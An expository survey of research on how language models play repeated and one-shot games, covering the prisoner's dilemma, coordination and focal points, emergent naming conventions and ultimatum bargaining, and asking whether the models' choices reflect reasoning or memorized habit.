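The written reasoning clearly changed the choice, since the weights and the prompt stayed the same. It is less clear whether it did so by improving the model's belief about its opponent. Defecting is the best action against the first three opponents, and cooperating is best against the one that copies. Before reasoning, the model's probability of defecting was between 27 and 34 percent against all four. Afterwards it was 83, 94 and 87 percent against the first three and 65 percent against the copier. Most of the improvement could therefore come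 from a general shift toward defection, which is right against three of the four opponents. The random opponent is the clearest example, because the model played well against it but rarely identified it.

Other results suggest that the belief did influence the choice. The model defected less against the copier than against the others, and when it identified the copier correctly, it tended to cooperate. Its belief also usually settled before its choice. Against the program that always cooperates, the belief typically stopped changing 40 percent of the way through the reasoning, and the choice at 98 percent. Changes in belief predicted later changes in the choice better than the reverse.

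More reasoning sometimes made the model's belief worse. In 94.6 percent of the rounds in which it ended with the wrong idea about the copier, it had held the right one earlier. After several rounds of mutual defection, it often decided that the copier was a program that always defects.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also removed single sentences and measured how the model's predictions for later sentences changed. In one round, removing the sentence noting that the opponent had almost always cooperated changed the predictions for later sentences in which the model settled on that belief. A more direct test of whether the belief determines the choice, which they did not run, would be to replace a correct belief with a false one, for example by writing that a cooperative opponent always copies, and check whether the model then cooperates.

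Reasoning that affects the choice may still leave out part of the cause. In one round against the copier, the researchers found signs of the word "exploit" in the model's activations 605 tokens before it appeared in the text. The model later wrote that the opponent was trying to exploit it, gave up its correct belief and defected.

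## Coordination games and the source of shared conventions

Two drivers who meet on a narrow road are safe if both keep left or both keep right. Neither can work out from the payoffs which side the other will choose. Thinking about the other driver does not help, because that driver has the same problem. Nash's rational argument for equilibrium requires a unique prediction, so it fails in games like this one.

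The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people often solve such problems by choosing an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who win a prize if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Random choices would match once in a hundred tries, but people often converge on 1, 50 or 100. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis explained how a solution can last. If most people have driven on the left, each driver expects the others to continue and so prefers the left too.

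Coordination games make it hard to distinguish reasoning from habit, because following a habit can be the best response if the partner probably shares it. Researchers can still look for reasoning by checking whether a model changes its choice when it has reason to expect that its partner won't follow the habit.

### Taking turns in the Battle of the Sexes

In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple wants to spend the evening together, but Row prefers football and Column prefers ballet:

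| | Football | Ballet |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| Ballet | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

In the Battle of the Sexes, the couple is in equilibrium if both go to football or both go to ballet, but each prefers a different one. In the stag hunt, which Georgousis and colleagues created by swapping two payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the players agree on which equilibrium is better. The Battle of the Sexes also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each player picks their favorite with probability 10/17. The couple then meets only 48 percent of the time, and each player earns about 4.1 on average, less than the 7 that either could get by always giving in.

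A couple who play many times can take turns, averaging (10 + 7)/2 = 8.5 points each per round. Neither can gain by breaking the pattern, since going elsewhere alone earns nothing. But the payoffs don't determine whether they take turns or always go to football, or who goes first. People sometimes settle into turn-taking anyway. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes a related game in which two players must choose different options, one of which pays more. In a 2016 experiment by Robert Hawkins and Robert Goldstone, some pairs reached almost perfect alternation, and turn-taking was more common when players could watch each other move before committing.

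### GPT-4 and a partner who alternates

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play one another in 144 two-player games with two actions per player. The 2025 version in *Nature Human Behaviour* added Claude 2, Llama 2 and an experiment with people. All of these models are long out of date. Each game lasted ten rounds, and the prompt gave the number of rounds, the payoffs and all earlier moves. The actions had neutral names such as F and J, and the models answered with a single letter, without written reasoning.

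Akata and colleagues divided each model's points by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favor every round. GPT-4 scored 0.99 in games where both players want the same outcome, 0.87 in the prisoner's dilemma family and 0.80 in the family that includes the Battle of the Sexes. They conclude that the models do well in games that reward self-interest and poorly in games that require coordination. The scores alone only weakly support this conclusion, because two players who alternated perfectly in the Battle of the Sexes would each score only 0.85.

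GPT-4 could do well in the prisoner's dilemma without predicting the other player. With payoffs of 8 for mutual cooperation, 5 for mutual defection, and 10 and 0 when only one player defects, it cooperated throughout with a program that always cooperates. When another program defected in the first round and then always cooperated, GPT-4 defected in all nine remaining rounds. It earned 90 points, compared with 72 if it had forgiven the program. This resembles Nash's strategy of never forgiving a defection. A player who reasoned backwards from the tenth round would have defected from the start, but GPT-4 did not even change its play in the last round. But it did respond when the researchers described its opponent. When they told it that the program would defect only once, it defected in every round, which is the best response. When they told it that the other player sometimes makes mistakes,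 it began cooperating again in round 3.

In the Battle of the Sexes, the key opponent was a program that alternated between the two options, starting with GPT-4's favorite. GPT-4 chose its favorite in all ten rounds, so their choices matched in only five. It earned 50 points but would have earned 85 if it had followed the pattern.

Akata and colleagues changed the letters, the order of the options, the units of the payoffs and the story, and GPT-4 still failed to alternate. They also changed the payoffs gradually until GPT-4's largest payoff came from the other option. GPT-4 switched to that option and stuck to it just as firmly. Its choices therefore depended on the payoffs, but they seem to have depended only on its own largest one, as may also have been the case in Lorè and Heydari's games.

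### Predicting the partner without responding

GPT-4 could recognize the alternating pattern. When the researchers asked it, as a player, to predict its partner's next move, it did so correctly from round 5 onward, and from round 3 onward when they showed it the same moves as a game between two other players.

The hope of teaching the partner to give in cannot explain GPT-4's stubbornness in the later rounds. GPT-4 lost 7 points by refusing to follow the partner in round 6. Even if the partner had then given in for good, GPT-4 would have gained only 6 points, 3 in round 8 and 3 in round 10.

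GPT-4's choices were therefore not best responses to the predictions it could make. This mismatch supports the view that GPT-4 followed a simple rule, choosing its favorite option, instead of reasoning about its partner. It is stronger evidence than a similar mismatch in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is the best choice whatever the partner does. However, the predictions and the choices came from separate prompts, so GPT-4 may have predicted its partner's move only when asked to, rather than ignoring a prediction when it chose.

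The researchers then had GPT-4 predict its partner's move before choosing its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. With this prompting, GPT-4 alternated its choices from round 5 onward and coordinated with its partner in eight of ten rounds.

Other results in the same experiment suggest that the prompt did not make GPT-4 take turns in general. When GPT-4 was the second player and used the prompt, it met the alternating program in only three of ten rounds, fewer than the five it would have got by never changing its choice. When two copies of GPT-4 both used the prompt, they met in every round, but always at the first player's favorite, so they did not share the benefit. These figures appear to come from single games, so they may not be typical.

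In the experiment with people, 195 participants played both the Battle of the Sexes and the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4, with or without the prediction prompt. The researchers told them their partner might be a person or a machine. With the prompt, the players coordinated more often in the Battle of the Sexes, and the people earned more. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores did not. People were also more likely to believe they had played a human. Predicting first evidently made GPT-4 a better partner, but the higher scores and more frequent coordination could come either from taking turns or from GPT-4 giving in.

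### Newer models in repeated coordination games

Affonso tested 25 newer models with the same payoffs and a similar prompt, and included an alternating program among their opponents. Across six coordination games, the models matched their partners' choices in 62 to 85 percent of rounds. Affonso takes this narrow range as a sign that models from different developers have converged on rational play. But the six games include matching pennies, in which equilibrium players match only half the time. The paper does not report results for the alternating program separately, so it does not show whether newer models have overcome GPT-4's failure.

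Kang (2026) shows mathematically, in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, that if all players predict each other's next move and play a best response to it, and their predictions become accurate, they eventually reach an equilibrium of the single round. That accuracy can be hard to achieve. For example, if each member of a couple expects the other to repeat last night's choice, and they start in different places, they will swap places every evening and never meet. Even players who predict well have no reason to start taking turns, because they never consider how today's choice affects later rounds.

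Kang tested the theory by having copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model from 2026, play each other in five repeated games. One version answered without reasoning, and another predicted the partner's next move before acting. A third inferred the partner's whole strategy and simulated the rest of the game before choosing. According to the theory, predicting one move ahead often leads to an equilibrium of the single round, but generally not to cooperation that depends on future rewards. Kang reports that the results agreed with this. But Kang supplied the reasoning procedure, as Gandhi and colleagues did in their experiment.

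### The language of the prompt

Translating a prompt leaves the payoffs unchanged, so it is a natural test of habit. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick play the Battle of the Sexes in English, Arabic and Vietnamese. Native speakers checked the translations. Each player had a cooperative or selfish personality, and in half the conditions the players exchanged messages before every choice.

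Rewards varied considerably between languages. Llama 4 earned at least as much with messages as without them in Vietnamese, but often slightly less in English and Arabic. When GPT-4o played repeatedly without messages, it started with almost no coordination and improved to a moderate level. With messages, it improved only slightly and coordinated less overall.

These differences could come from habits the models learned separately in each language. A language could also be a legitimate cue, since two players who both read Vietnamese might expect each other to follow a Vietnamese custom. But Buscemi and colleagues ran each condition only ten times and report wide confidence intervals, so some of the differences may be chance. It is also unclear why messages didn't help more, but if both players used them to argue for their own favorite, they would still have had to decide who should give in.

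### Which options stand out to a model

In a one-shot game, players cannot learn a convention from each other, so any agreement must come from what they already share. Aharon and colleagues used questions that economists had put to about 50 people each in Amsterdam and Nottingham. In one, players chose among Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Depending on the version of the instructions, players had to pick any option, guess what a partner had picked, or try to choose the same option as a partner.

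The researchers measured agreement by multiplying the number of options, m, by the probability that two randomly chosen replies match. If $n_j$ of the n replies name option j, this gives

$$m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{n_j(n_j-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Random choices score about 1, and unanimous replies to a question with five options score 5. These are the average scores for people and for two families of open models, mostly from 2024:

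| | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People picked almost at random when they had no partner and agreed much more when they needed to match, so they must have set aside their own tastes and considered what someone else would choose. The models agreed nearly as often when they were only picking as when they needed to match. Most of their coordination therefore seems to come from preferences that copies of a model and closely related models already share.

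The models sometimes did no better when trying to match a partner than when simply picking an option, even when they could have scored much higher. A model could keep its choice because it correctly reasons that its partner has the same favorite, but this does not explain those cases. For example, people offered champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy scored 1.46 when simply picking and 4.33 when trying to match, when they mostly chose money. The models scored 2.80 when picking and 2.71 when trying to match, and often chose chocolate.

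More reasoning did not help GPT-oss-120B, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025. It often wrote a long argument and then chose the first option on the list, a rule that Aharon and colleagues call arbitrary. They had shuffled the options between runs and did not mention this in the prompt. Choosing the first option would be a good rule if both players saw the same list, and the models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested also coordinated on the first action listed.

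Models can also reason about a partner and still choose badly. When GPT-oss-120B was asked to match someone from Nottingham on one of the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, it often chose 1978 because the city's football club won the league that year. People mostly chose 2000. Without the hint about Nottingham, many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number on the list. Both answers have a reason behind them, but neither stands out to most people. When the researchers mixed GPT-oss-120B's answers with those of people trying to coordinate in Nottingham, agreement fell by 0.87 points compared with people alone. The hint about Nottingham reduced the loss to 0.49 points.

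### Names that a group settles on

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) studies how a convention can form during play. The researchers formed groups of 24 copies of one model and repeatedly paired two copies at random. Each chose one of ten letters, and both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they differed. The prompt showed each copy its last five interactions but did not mention the group. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, all released in 2024 or earlier.

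Every group settled on one letter, usually within 15 rounds per copy. Groups of up to 200 copies also reached agreement. No copy was trying to create a shared name, and each could succeed by reacting to its recent partners. In trials with only two letters, copies kept a letter after a first success 99.4 percent of the time and switched after a first failure 97.3 percent of the time. Switching after a failure there means copying the last partner, so this is an evolutionary process that needs very little reasoning.

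Some preferences existed before play began. When copies of a model could choose from the whole alphabet, most started with A, and the groups always settled on it. Training had given them a focal point, so they had little to learn during play. When the choice was limited to ten letters that did not include A, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no significant preference in their first choices, but their groups still settled on some letters more often than others.

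Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can develop a bias through interaction even when its members have none individually. Their data suggest that the members did have a bias, but one that a first choice could not reveal. After one history of two failed rounds with the letters M and Q, a copy of the model chose M with probability 0.848. After the same history with the letters swapped, it chose Q with probability only 0.451. The two probabilities would have been equal if the copy had treated the letters equally. The difference must come from the model's weights, since nothing else distinguished the letters. The groups formed their conventions during play, but training made some outcomes more likely.

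The researchers also tested whether an established name could change. They started with groups in which every copy remembered only successes with one letter, then added members that always used the other. With enough of these members, the rest of the group switched. Overturning a letter that groups tended to favor took a larger minority. Copies with a fixed preference for one letter would not have switched. These copies kept using a name only while enough of their partners did, which is how Lewis thought conventions among people survive.

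## Adaptation to opponents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can survive much as a convention does, because each player has a reason to cooperate only while the other does. Unlike in a single round, the best choice depends on how the opponent will respond and how likely the game is to continue, so a model that reasons should take both into account.

### How the chance of another round changes the game

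Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, as in the matrix in the first section, and after every round the players meet again with probability δ. Both use the strategy Nash described, now called Grim Trigger: they cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. A player who keeps cooperating earns 3 in every round, while one who defects earns 5 once and 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

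$$\frac{3}{1-\delta}\ \ge\ 5+\frac{\delta}{1-\delta},\qquad\text{which means}\qquad \delta\ \ge\ \frac{5-3}{5-1}=\frac12$$

No punishment is harsher than permanent defection, so if the chance of another round is below one half, no threat can keep both players cooperating. Milder strategies need a higher chance to sustain cooperation. Tit-for-Tat, which won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980, starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. An opponent who alternates between defecting and cooperating against it earns 5 and then 0 every two rounds, instead of 3 and 3. Alternating is the better choice if the chance of another round is below two-thirds.

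Even when the chance of another round is above one half, always defecting remains an equilibrium, so a player who reasons need not cooperate. Games in which another round is unlikely are clearer tests, as are games with a known last round, because defecting in that round earns more whatever the opponent does. Unbroken cooperation can also be an equilibrium when the prompt doesn't say when the game will end, as in Georgousis and colleagues' games. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) makes this point about models that cooperated at rates of 0.89 to 0.95 over 15 rounds without being told when the game would end.

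### Seven tournaments

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, told models the chance that a match would end after each round and varied it between tournaments. In the first six tournaments, 24 players all played one another: two copies each of an OpenAI model, a Google model and ten classic programs, including Tit-for-Tat, Grim Trigger, a program that moves at random and a Bayesian program that estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is using. Over five phases, strategies with above-average scores tended to gain copies, and the others tended to lose them. The seventh tournament had four copies each of three companies' models, the Bayesian program and the random one.

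The older pair of models were GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the newer pair were GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Claude 3 Haiku joined them in the last tournament. Each model saw up to 20 earlier moves of the match and wrote a short rationale before every move. The models made 31,949 decisions in all, but each tournament ran only once.

| Models and ending chance | Gemini cooperated (%) | OpenAI cooperated (%) | Gemini copies, start → end | OpenAI copies, start → end |
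|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, 10% | 63.1 | 80.9 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Older, 25% | 47.3 | 80.2 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Newer, 10% | 85.2 | 87.6 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| Newer, 25% | 76.8 | 87.1 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 2 |
| Newer, 75% | 2.2 | 95.7 | 2 → 16 | 2 → 0 |
| Newer, 10%, random player added every phase | 84.4 | 87.3 | 2 → 3 | 2 → 2 |
| Three companies, 10% | 92.5 | 95.7 | 4 → 6 | 4 → 3 |

Claude cooperated in 95.8 percent of its moves and went from four copies to five.

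Survival is weak evidence of reasoning. When the newer models played with a 25 percent ending chance, every strategy, including the random one, kept exactly two copies. With a 75 percent ending chance, the only survivor besides Gemini was a fixed program that defects first and then copies its opponent. Gemini and OpenAI also scored similarly in that tournament, averaging 2.21 and 2.17 points per move, but the rule for adding copies magnified small differences.

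The cooperation rates are more informative. Only the 75 percent tournament exceeds the threshold of one half. In that tournament, Gemini almost stopped cooperating, while OpenAI's model cooperated as often as in any other.

### The case for reasoning over memory

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memory could not have guided the models in such unfamiliar situations. No published tournament included these language models as rivals, matches ended at random, and some opponents chose their moves at random. But a player can apply a memorized rule to an opponent it has never met. Most of the classic programs used a fixed rule against these same new rivals.

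Payne and Alloui-Cros also point out that the models were presumably trained on the same literature, yet played differently. In the tournament with models from three companies, Claude cooperated 63 percent of the time after an opponent had exploited it, OpenAI's model 47 percent and Gemini 9 percent. This makes it unlikely that all three were repeating the same textbook answer. However, companies also train their models on different examples and rewards, which could have given the models different habits. If the models had calculated from the same payoffs with the same goal, they should, if anything, have played more alike. OpenAI's model looks like a habitual cooperator, since its cooperation rate stayed between 80 and 96 percent in all seven tournaments.

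Gemini 2.5 Flash provides better evidence of reasoning. With a 75 percent ending chance, a match lasts 1.33 rounds on average, so most of its choices were opening moves, made before it had any information about its opponent. The stated ending chance must therefore have caused most of the drop in cooperation. It is unclear whether Gemini weighed the payoffs or applied a rule from its training data, such as defecting when the game will probably end soon. Changing the payoffs could help to distinguish these explanations. If the payoff for mutual defection were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would rise to (5−3)/(5−2), or two-thirds. With a 60 percent chance of another round, cooperation could last under the old payoffs but not under the new ones.

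The models' rationales often describe the opponent, which Payne and Alloui-Cros take as a sign of adaptation. In one, Gemini recognized a program that alternates between cooperating and defecting, and decided to defect. But according to the same rationale, defecting was better whichever move came next, so Gemini did not need to recognize the pattern to make that choice.

### Whether the rationales guided the moves

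Two older language models coded a sample of 3,194 rationales for mentions of the time horizon and the opponent. In the tournament where matches had a 75 percent chance of ending after each round, 146 of Gemini's 148 sampled rationales mentioned the horizon. Gemini cooperated in only one of those 146 cases, after miscalculating the expected length of the match as four rounds, which would be correct if the chance of ending were 25 percent. In another match, an OpenAI model wrote that both players had always cooperated, although its opponent had just defected. The model then cooperated.

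Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that these mistakes show that the rationales shaped the moves, since a model that chose directly from the record would probably have defected in the second case. The mistakes are better evidence than a sensible explanation of a sensible move. But a model already inclined to cooperate could also have written a false account to justify cooperating. In the 25 percent tournament, OpenAI's newer model cooperated after 19 percent of the rounds in which its opponent had exploited it, so it did not need to misread the record to cooperate.

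Their statistical evidence is harder to interpret. After an opponent defected, OpenAI's models retaliated 76 percent of the time when the rationale discussed the opponent's thinking and never when it did not. A rationale for retaliating almost has to discuss the opponent, so the pattern may come partly from how the coders classified the text. A model can also mention a fact without using it. In one rationale, an OpenAI model cited the 75 percent chance of the game ending and still recommended cooperating to build trust. Stopping the rationale after each sentence, as Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube did with a small reasoning model, would show whether the text changed the choice.

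### Reconstructing a strategy from choices

A strategy specifies what a player will do after every possible history, but a match shows only one history. Researchers can compare a model's moves with those of known strategies, or ask the model what it would do after hypothetical histories.

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024), in *Nicer Than Humans*, used the first method on Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all now outdated. Each model played 100-round games against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. A statistical program then estimated which of eight known strategies best explained the model's moves. Llama 3 resembled Grim Trigger against every opponent. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 resembled it against hostile opponents but were closer to always cooperating against those that cooperated more than about 60 percent of the time.

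This method may not distinguish strategies that behave alike in the games played. An opponent that cooperates half the time first defects in round 2 on average, and after that Grim Trigger makes the same moves as a player who always defects. The method also cannot be used to identify a strategy that is missing from the researchers' list.

The opponents in Fontana and colleagues' experiments never reacted to what the model did, so defecting in every round earned the most against all of them. The models still cooperated more with friendlier opponents, which Fontana and colleagues interpret as a minimum level of strategic behavior. The models were reciprocating cooperation, which makes sense until a player has reason to think that the opponent will not respond. Llama 2 also made a mistake unrelated to strategy when the prompt included the whole history of play. Against an opponent that always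 defected, it soon defected too, but it drifted back to full cooperation after round 50. Showing it only the last ten rounds prevented this.

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, used the second method. They called the actions L and R, did not name the game, and asked for one letter with no explanation. Each model answered 50 times for the first round and 50 times after each possible outcome of the previous round. The percentages of cooperative answers describe a strategy that remembers one round:

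| | First round | Both cooperated | Only the opponent defected | Only the model defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82 | 100 | 0 | 2 | 42 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 54 | 100 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 100 | 26 | 98 | 56 |

GPT-4o's answers match Grim Trigger. Claude's match a strategy called Forgiver, which defects only right after the opponent has exploited it. With the complete strategy, researchers can calculate how a model would do against opponents it has never played and check whether the strategy is an equilibrium. An opponent who always defects against Forgiver earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. That averages 3, the same as mutual cooperation, but the 5 comes first, so always defecting earns more than cooperating if there is any chance that the game will end. Forgiver is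 therefore an equilibrium only in a game that never ends.

The five percentages can leave out part of a strategy. In the one-round table, Claude always cooperates after mutual cooperation. But when Pal and colleagues considered the last two rounds, they found that Claude always defected after mutual cooperation if the opponent had exploited it in the round before. The method also doesn't show why a model responds as it does to each outcome.

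Payne and Alloui-Cros had calculated similar percentages from real matches. Pal and colleagues object that these percentages are averages over different histories, not strategies. For example, a player with a fixed strategy of forgiving the first defection but not the second forgives every defection by an opponent who defects once, but only half of the defections by an opponent who defects twice. When Payne and Alloui-Cros kept adding a random player, Gemini's cooperation after being exploited rose from 3.4 to 11.0 percent. They interpret this as adaptation to noise, but a fixed strategy facing different opponents could produce the same increase.

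### Changing the ending chance and the payoffs

Pal and colleagues then told the models that the game would end after each round with a probability of 1, 10, 20 or 50 percent. Claude's answers did not change, and Llama's hardly did. Gemini's cooperation in the first round fell from 98 percent when the chance of ending was 1 percent to either 20 or 46 percent when it was 50 percent (the paper's tables disagree). GPT-5 almost always cooperated in the first round, but its cooperation after exploiting its opponent fell from 86 to 18 percent. Gemini and GPT-5 could reason before answering, while the other three models had to answer at once.

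Adapting did not lead Gemini or GPT-5 to an equilibrium. Llama gave an equilibrium strategy, close to Grim Trigger, at every tested probability of the game ending. This does not show that Llama reasoned better, because it also cooperated in all 50 answers about a one-round game, where defecting is dominant. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated in that game. Claude and GPT-4o therefore distinguished a single round from repeated play, but Claude ignored how long the repeated game was likely to last.

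Even a 50 percent chance of ending is exactly at the threshold, so cooperation could be sustained at all four ending chances. Pal and colleagues also varied the payoffs. Each player gets 10 for mutual cooperation and x for mutual defection, and when only one defects, the defector gets 10 + x and the other gets 0. The threshold for δ is then x/10. As x rose from 0 to 9, Gemini's first-round cooperation fell from 100 to 10 percent. GPT-4o became less forgiving after mutual defection, which shows that a model can respond to payoffs without written reasoning. Claude gave the same answers throughout.

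A change of wording could matter more than a change of payoffs. Adding the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o defect in every first round, while GPT-5 continued to cooperate in the first round. The original prompt had not told the models to maximize anything, so the added sentence gave them a goal, but defecting from the start is a poor way to collect points over several rounds if the opponent retaliates. The older GPT-4 also reacted strongly to wording. Pal and colleagues note that Akata and colleagues found it defected in every round once the prompt mentioned even a tiny chance of the game ending.

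### The last round and newer models

Pal and colleagues also had the five models play one another for ten rounds, and the prompt stated the number of rounds. Only GPT-5 defected in the last round, and it cooperated in the first nine. This is the best response to an opponent using Grim Trigger. It earns 9 × 3 + 5 = 32 points, compared with 30 for always cooperating or for defecting in both of the last two rounds.

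Affonso found a similar change in newer Google models. In ten-round cooperation games, including public goods games as well as prisoner's dilemmas, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated almost every time in round 1 and 57 percent of the time in round 10.

Affonso suggests that Claude values cooperation for its own sake, but adds that it may instead simply lack the tendency to reason backward from the last round. Claude Opus 4.6 did not cooperate unconditionally, but 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5 percent after its opponent defected. Its decline to 57 percent may not be an endgame effect, because it played against fixed programs, some of which defect often. A model that answers cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection would decline in the same way even if it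 ignored the last round. Gemini's sudden drop to zero is much harder to explain unless it took the last round into account, although a memorized rule to defect in that round would produce the same drop without backward reasoning.

Newer models were not consistently more or less cooperative than older ones. The cooperation rate fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. The same model can also behave very differently in different experiments. Llama 3.3 always cooperated after mutual cooperation in Pal and colleagues' test, but in Affonso's it cooperated only 14.3 percent of the time after its opponent cooperated and 22.2 percent after its opponent defected. The games and prompts differed, but a model with a stable way of reasoning about opponents should not vary this much between them.

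Some open models cooperate even when they cannot expect the same partner to reward them. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, told models that their opponent would change between rounds. People in comparable experiments cooperated 28.5 percent of the time, while several models cooperated more than 80 percent of the time.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of the horizon by giving small open models the same past moves but different instructions about whether the game would continue. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma, the models cooperated 61 percent of the time when told that the round was the last and 64 percent when told that there was a 99 percent chance of another. The horizon mattered more in a game about sharing a limited resource, where the same change in instructions raised restraint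 from 44 to 59 percent.

Liu and colleagues also compared seven model families before and after post-training. In 200-round games of the three-player dilemma, at the payoffs most favorable to cooperation, the models cooperated an average of 54 percent of the time after pre-training alone, 16 percent after supervised fine-tuning and 12 percent after further training on preferences or rewards. Later training changed how the models played, but the pre-trained models may not have had a strategy for it to replace. They cooperated 53 to 54 percent of the time at all four payoff settings, close to the rate expected from random choice.

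## Bargaining and the ultimatum game

A player who knows which move is last can work out what will happen there and reason back to the present move. Game theorists call this backward induction, and its best-known use is in the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers a way to divide a sum of money. The other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer, and if they reject it, neither player gets anything. If the sum is ten one-dollar bills, a responder who cares only about money will accept any offer of at least one dollar, because one dollar is better than nothing. A proposer who foresees this offers one dollar and keeps nine.

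Backward induction is a stricter test than Nash equilibrium. Suppose the responder's strategy is to reject anything below five dollars, and the proposer offers five. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so the even split is also a Nash equilibrium. Backward induction rules it out because the responder's threat to reject lower offers isn't believable. A responder who rejected an offer of four dollars would lose four dollars.

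People don't play the ultimatum game as backward induction predicts. Proposers typically offer 40 to 50 percent of the total (Guan, He and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*), and responders often reject low offers.

### What a fair offer can mean

A language model that offers 40 dollars out of 100 may be copying what people do, may put some value on fairness, or may be selfish and good at predicting which offers will be accepted. If responders accept 20 dollars half the time and 40 dollars 95 percent of the time, a proposer earns an average of 40 dollars by offering 20 (0.5 × 80) and 57 dollars by offering 40 (0.95 × 60). *Beating the Pool, Not the Game* (2026) describes a bargaining program built on this idea. The program calculates shares by backward induction, but it never offers a human less than 37 percent or another AI agent less than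 26 percent, because people reject lopsided splits.

The responder's choice is easier to interpret than the proposer's because the responder doesn't have to predict what the other player will do. In a single round, rejecting a positive offer always loses money. A model that rejects one is following a norm, giving weight to something besides its own payoff, or misreading the rules.

Guan and colleagues ran the game with language-model agents, each with a profile based on a real respondent to the World Values Survey. The average offer was 41 percent, and responders rejected low offers much more often than high ones. Guan and colleagues see this as human-like bounded rationality, but they had given each agent a person to imitate, so imitation is the simplest explanation. When 300 pairs played ten rounds, the average offer fell from 40.0 to 26.9 percent. Rejections peaked at 19 percent in round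 7 and fell to about 2 percent by the end. Proposers may have learned from experience what responders would accept. If so, they moved by an evolutive route towards the low offers implied by backward induction.

### GPT-4 and an extra turn

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, introduced NegotiationArena, a platform on which language models bargain with each other. One of their experiments tested whether GPT-4, long since replaced, could play a version of the ultimatum game with one more turn. Like altered payoffs in a simultaneous game, the extra turn changes the right answer without changing much else. With ten units to divide, the two versions work like this:

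| | Two turns | Three turns |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 1 | Player 1 makes an offer | Player 1 makes an offer |
| Turn 2 | Player 2 accepts or rejects | Player 2 accepts or makes a counteroffer |
| Turn 3 | – | Player 1 accepts or rejects |
| Predicted split | 9 for Player 1, 1 for Player 2 | 1 for Player 1, 9 for Player 2 |

In the three-turn game, Player 1 should accept anything above zero on turn 3. Player 2 should therefore offer one unit on turn 2 and keep nine. Player 2 should also turn down any opening offer below nine, since waiting brings nine. Player 1 ends up with one unit whatever the opening offer is. The extra turn reverses the split, but the final decision in both games is between taking a positive amount and getting nothing.

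Bianchi and colleagues tested that final decision by making the last offer themselves. They tried every amount from 0 to 10 and had GPT-4 respond 20 times to each. GPT-4 accepted almost every positive offer in the two-turn game, but in the three-turn game it accepted less often as the offers got smaller.

In the two-turn game, GPT-4's written reasoning sometimes mentioned the ultimatum game by name. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that the model had memorized the rule of accepting any positive offer, and they conclude that its rational play did not fully carry over to the new version. GPT-4 accepted low offers only in the famous version, which supports the memorization explanation. If it had been copying people, it would have rejected low offers in both games, and if it had been comparing payoffs, it would have accepted them in both.

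But the two games differ in more than how well known they are. In the three-turn game, the player who makes the final decision started with all the money and has just had an offer rejected, so a low counteroffer may seem more unfair. GPT-4 may also have misunderstood when the game ended. Bianchi and colleagues report that all their models had some trouble with the rules, and rejecting a low offer makes sense for a player who expects another turn. A two-turn game in which the responder starts with the money would separate recall from the unfairness explanation.

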